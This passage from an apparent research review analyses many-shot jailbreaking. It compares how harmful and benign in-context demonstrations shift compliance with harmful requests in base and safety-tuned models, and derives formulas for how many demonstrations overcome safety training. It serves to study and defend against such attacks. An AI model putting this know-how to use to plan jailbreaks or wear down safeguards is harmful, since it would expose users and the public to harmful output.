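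For Llama, β₂ was −0.1782. Going from no benign demonstrations to 32 raises ln(N_b + 1) from 0 to ln 33, or about 3.50, so the log odds change by −0.1782 × 3.50 = −0.62. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.62), or about 0.54. If the model complied 50% of the time with no benign demonstrations, its odds would fall from 1 to 0.54, and its compliance rate would fall to about 35%.

The last column of this table gives the same calculation for all four models.

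| Tuned model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | A 50% rate after adding 32 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.0319 | 53% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.0118 | 49% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.2010 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.1782 | 35% |

OLMo's coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-OSS-20B's coefficient is significant (p = 0.011) but deserves little weight, because the regression treats about 42,000 answers as independent although they come from the same 1,404 requests asked repeatedly. The results for Llama and Gemma are far too strong for this lack of independence to matter.

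The benign demonstrations used ordinary requests unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer from them that the assistant is the usual helpful and harmless kind, which refuses harmful requests. The result was similar when the benign requests sounded alarming but were harmless, or were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones. The models therefore seem to respond to whether the assistant helped with something harmful, not to the subject or wording of the requests.

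If benign examples can make a tuned model more cautious, a demonstrated refusal should be a more efficient way to do it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed safety demonstration to a prompt full of harmful ones substantially reduced harmful answers, with little loss of usefulness. As with URIAL, people who download the weights can leave the added demonstration out.

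### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization

Dai and Patel repeated the test on two earlier checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to see when benign demonstrations stopped having a clear effect on compliance. β₂ was +0.0919 after supervised fine-tuning alone. At that value, adding 32 benign demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.38, which would raise a 50% compliance rate to 58%. β₂ was −0.0114 after preference optimization and −0.0118 after the final stage of reinforcement learning, neither clearly different from zero.

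After supervised fine-tuning, examples of harmless help made the model somewhat more willing to give harmful help, but preference optimization removed this effect. One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning leaves refusal tied to general cooperativeness, so a prompt full of cooperative examples weakens refusal. Dai and Patel consider their results consistent with this explanation, but they leave open whether the model's internal workings changed in that way. They could test only one model family because few developers release intermediate training checkpoints.

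A training stage can affect a model differently depending on whether the prompt includes demonstrations. Latif and colleagues found that preference optimization slightly raised OLMo 3 7B's share of unsafe answers when the prompt had no demonstrations. A gap measured without demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to the gap with them.

The results also suggest that benign demonstrations alone could widen the gap. They may raise a base model's compliance by leading it to give answers instead of non-answers, and they would lower compliance in a tuned model that reacts as Llama and Gemma did.

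### Delaying compliance or preventing it

On the inference account, each harmful demonstration multiplies the odds that the model is reading a text in which every request gets an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training has cut those odds to 1 to 1,000,000 and that each harmful demonstration multiplies them by 5. The odds pass 1 to 1 once

n > ln(1,000,000) / ln 5 = 13.8 / 1.61 = 8.6

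so the model needs nine demonstrations before it is more likely to comply than not. Safety training that reduced the odds by a further factor of five would delay this by just one demonstration.

Now suppose that the base model starts with even odds of refusing a harmful request, as many base models refuse about half of them, and that it responds to each demonstration in the same way.

| Harmful demonstrations | Base model complies | Tuned model complies | Gap in points |
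|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.001% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.01% | 99 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 28% | 72 |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 66% | 34 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% | 9 |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | under 1 |

As harmful demonstrations are added, the gap between the base and safety-tuned models nearly doubles before it closes. Safety training therefore appears to hold up very well in a test that stops at three demonstrations, the usual number for base models, but appears to make no difference by twelve.

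Training could also reduce the effect of each harmful demonstration. If each one multiplied the tuned model's odds of complying by 1.5 instead of 5, it would take 35 demonstrations, and if each one left the odds unchanged, no number would be enough.

Bigelow and colleagues derive a more general formula for the crossover, the point at which the two kinds of behaviour become equally likely. Let b be the log of the prior odds, γ the strength of the demonstrations and α the rate at which additional ones lose their force. Then

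N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With b = −13.8, γ = 1.61 and α = 0, this gives 8.6 demonstrations, as in the example. With α = 0.5, it gives about 74. Lowering the prior odds also has a much larger effect when α is 0.5. Reducing them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 raises the number of demonstrations required from 19 to 74, compared with an increase from 5 to 9 when α is 0.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this by changing the prior directly. They added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which should shift the log odds by a constant amount regardless of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from 2024, the formula's predicted crossovers correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. This supports treating the prior and the demonstrations as separate influences whose effects add, at least for yes-or-no questions about personality.

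N* depends on b and γ only through their ratio, so researchers can't tell from a delayed crossover alone whether training changed b or γ. Halving γ delays the crossover exactly as much as doubling the size of b. To distinguish the two, researchers need the whole curve or independent evidence about the starting point.

Dai and Patel's results contain a little of that evidence. OLMo's compliance rose with the harmful share of demonstrations, but GPT-OSS-20B's hardly moved even with 128 demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the odds of compliance were about 0.19 for OLMo and 0.11 for GPT-OSS-20B. If the models differed only in these priors, and each demonstration multiplied the odds by 5, GPT-OSS-20B would lag OLMo by less than one demonstration. Each demonstration therefore seems to be weaker evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, and Dai and Patel suspect that its developers trained it to resist long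 series of harmful examples. But its 10.3% compliance rate is an average across requests. If GPT-OSS-20B always complies with a few mild requests and has extremely low odds of complying with the rest, a lower prior could still explain the difference.

The factor of 5 was also far too high for Llama. Its compliance rate rose from 34% to 51%, so 48 harmful demonstrations mixed with 16 benign ones only about doubled the average odds of compliance.

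Earlier results on tuned models are mixed. The safety training tested in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) raised the number of demonstrations needed to elicit harmful responses but didn't remove the effect. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* found that the probability of harmful output from Llama models plateaued at a safe level, even with very many examples.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument that a sufficiently long prompt should always succeed. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part with weight α (a different quantity from Bigelow and colleagues' α). They prove that if α is above zero and the two parts are distinguishable enough, some prompt will make the model behave like the ill-behaved part. Training that makes bad behaviour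 rare but doesn't eliminate it therefore can't guarantee safety. The proof assumes that each additional sentence keeps adding evidence. This assumption would fail for a model on which harmful demonstrations have no effect, and might fail for a model with a limited context window, which may run out of room before the prompt is long enough.

Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the ill-behaved part easier to distinguish. Such training would lower the prior for harmful behaviour but increase the effect of each harmful demonstration, so the tuned model could in principle come to comply more often than the base model. In the invented example, if each demonstration multiplied the tuned model's odds by 25, it would overtake the base model at the ninth demonstration. The difference would be barely visible, because both models would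 already comply with more than 99.9% of requests. A measurable reversal would need another cause, such as a base model that keeps producing non-answers.

### Does training change only the prior?

Arora and colleagues tested this first on small models that they pretrained from scratch on artificial text from five sources with different statistical patterns. They then fine-tuned the models on only one source and put examples from the others in the prompt to see whether the suppressed patterns would return.

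A small amount of supervised fine-tuning greatly changed the models' prior for each source but left their knowledge of the sources largely intact, so examples could bring a suppressed pattern back. With more training, the models also gave less probability to the suppressed patterns themselves, though larger models needed more training for this to happen. Preference optimization changed what the models had learned about every source, including the one it was supposed to favour. Whether training only delays the return of a behaviour therefore depends on the kind and amount of training.

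*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) found a purer case of a changed prior, also in small models. After further training on data that lacked a certain kind of pattern, a model recognised the pattern seven steps later than an ideal learner with the original prior would have, but no later than one with the new prior. Retraining on the original data restored the old behaviour within 200 to 600 training steps, although the further training had lasted 20,000. The models learned simple artificial tasks, so the result shows that further training can change a model's prior, but not that safety training does.

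### The same demonstrations for a base model and its tuned version

Arora and colleagues then gave harmful demonstrations to both the base and Instruct versions of the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B. They built 50 prompts for each of several tests and filled most of the context window with examples. For harmful requests, they measured the probability that the next answer would start with a compliant opening shared by all the demonstrated answers, rather than having a judge score answers the models wrote.

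They fitted the results with a formula that can be written as

p = w · P⁺ + (1 − w) · P⁻

where w is the probability, given the demonstrations so far, that the text is of the demonstrated kind. P⁺ is the probability of the demonstrated response in such a text, and P⁻ its probability in any other text. As examples accumulate, w approaches 1 and p approaches P⁺. Unlike the simple odds formula, this one has a ceiling, which may be well below 100%.

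The tests also included yes-or-no questions on three undesirable personality traits. Arora and colleagues ran these separately with examples showing the trait and with examples showing its absence, so each trait has two ceilings.

| Test | Fitted ceiling, base | Fitted ceiling, tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.99 and 1.00 | −0.38 |
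| Narcissism | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.98 and 1.00 | −0.37 to −0.45 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 1.00 | −0.35 to −0.39 |

The gap persisted on harmful requests but reversed on the personality questions. The tuned model matched the demonstrated personality almost every time, while the base model did so only slightly more than half the time. Arora and colleagues note that the base model's performance degraded. The tuned model also had a higher ceiling on logic puzzles and on harmless true-or-false questions, where it reached 0.89 against the base model's 0.53. Harmful requests were the only exception to the tuned model's generally better ability to follow examples.

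Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning only lowered the prior for harmful behaviour and did not affect how well the model could learn it from examples. The personality-test results fit this conclusion, but the harmful-request results fit it less well. A lower prior would delay the rise in p without lowering its ceiling, yet the tuned model's ceiling was less than half of the base model's. Taken at face value, those figures suggest that tuning also reduced the effect harmful demonstrations could have.

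There are good reasons to doubt these ceilings. They are parameters of a fitted curve, and the formula fitted the tuned Llama model worse on harmful requests than on any other test. The formula's typical error on those requests was 19% of the average probability, compared with about 2% on the personality questions. The opening is also an imperfect sign of compliance, because a model can help without using it, or produce it and then decline. In Dai and Patel's experiment, 51.5% of the same tuned Llama model's refusals copied a demonstrated opening that signalled help. The base model's 0.85 may likewise reflect copying as much as willingness to help.

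Even on a harmless task, a base model and its tuned version can gain different amounts from examples, and either one can gain more. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave both versions of several models the same texts, with up to 16 labelled examples, and measured how well they could tell AI-written texts from others. On chat texts, the OLMo 2 7B base model improved by 0.55 on a standard measure of discrimination, while its tuned version improved by 0.01. On textbook passages, the Qwen3 8B base model got worse by 0.13, while its tuned version improved by 0.18.
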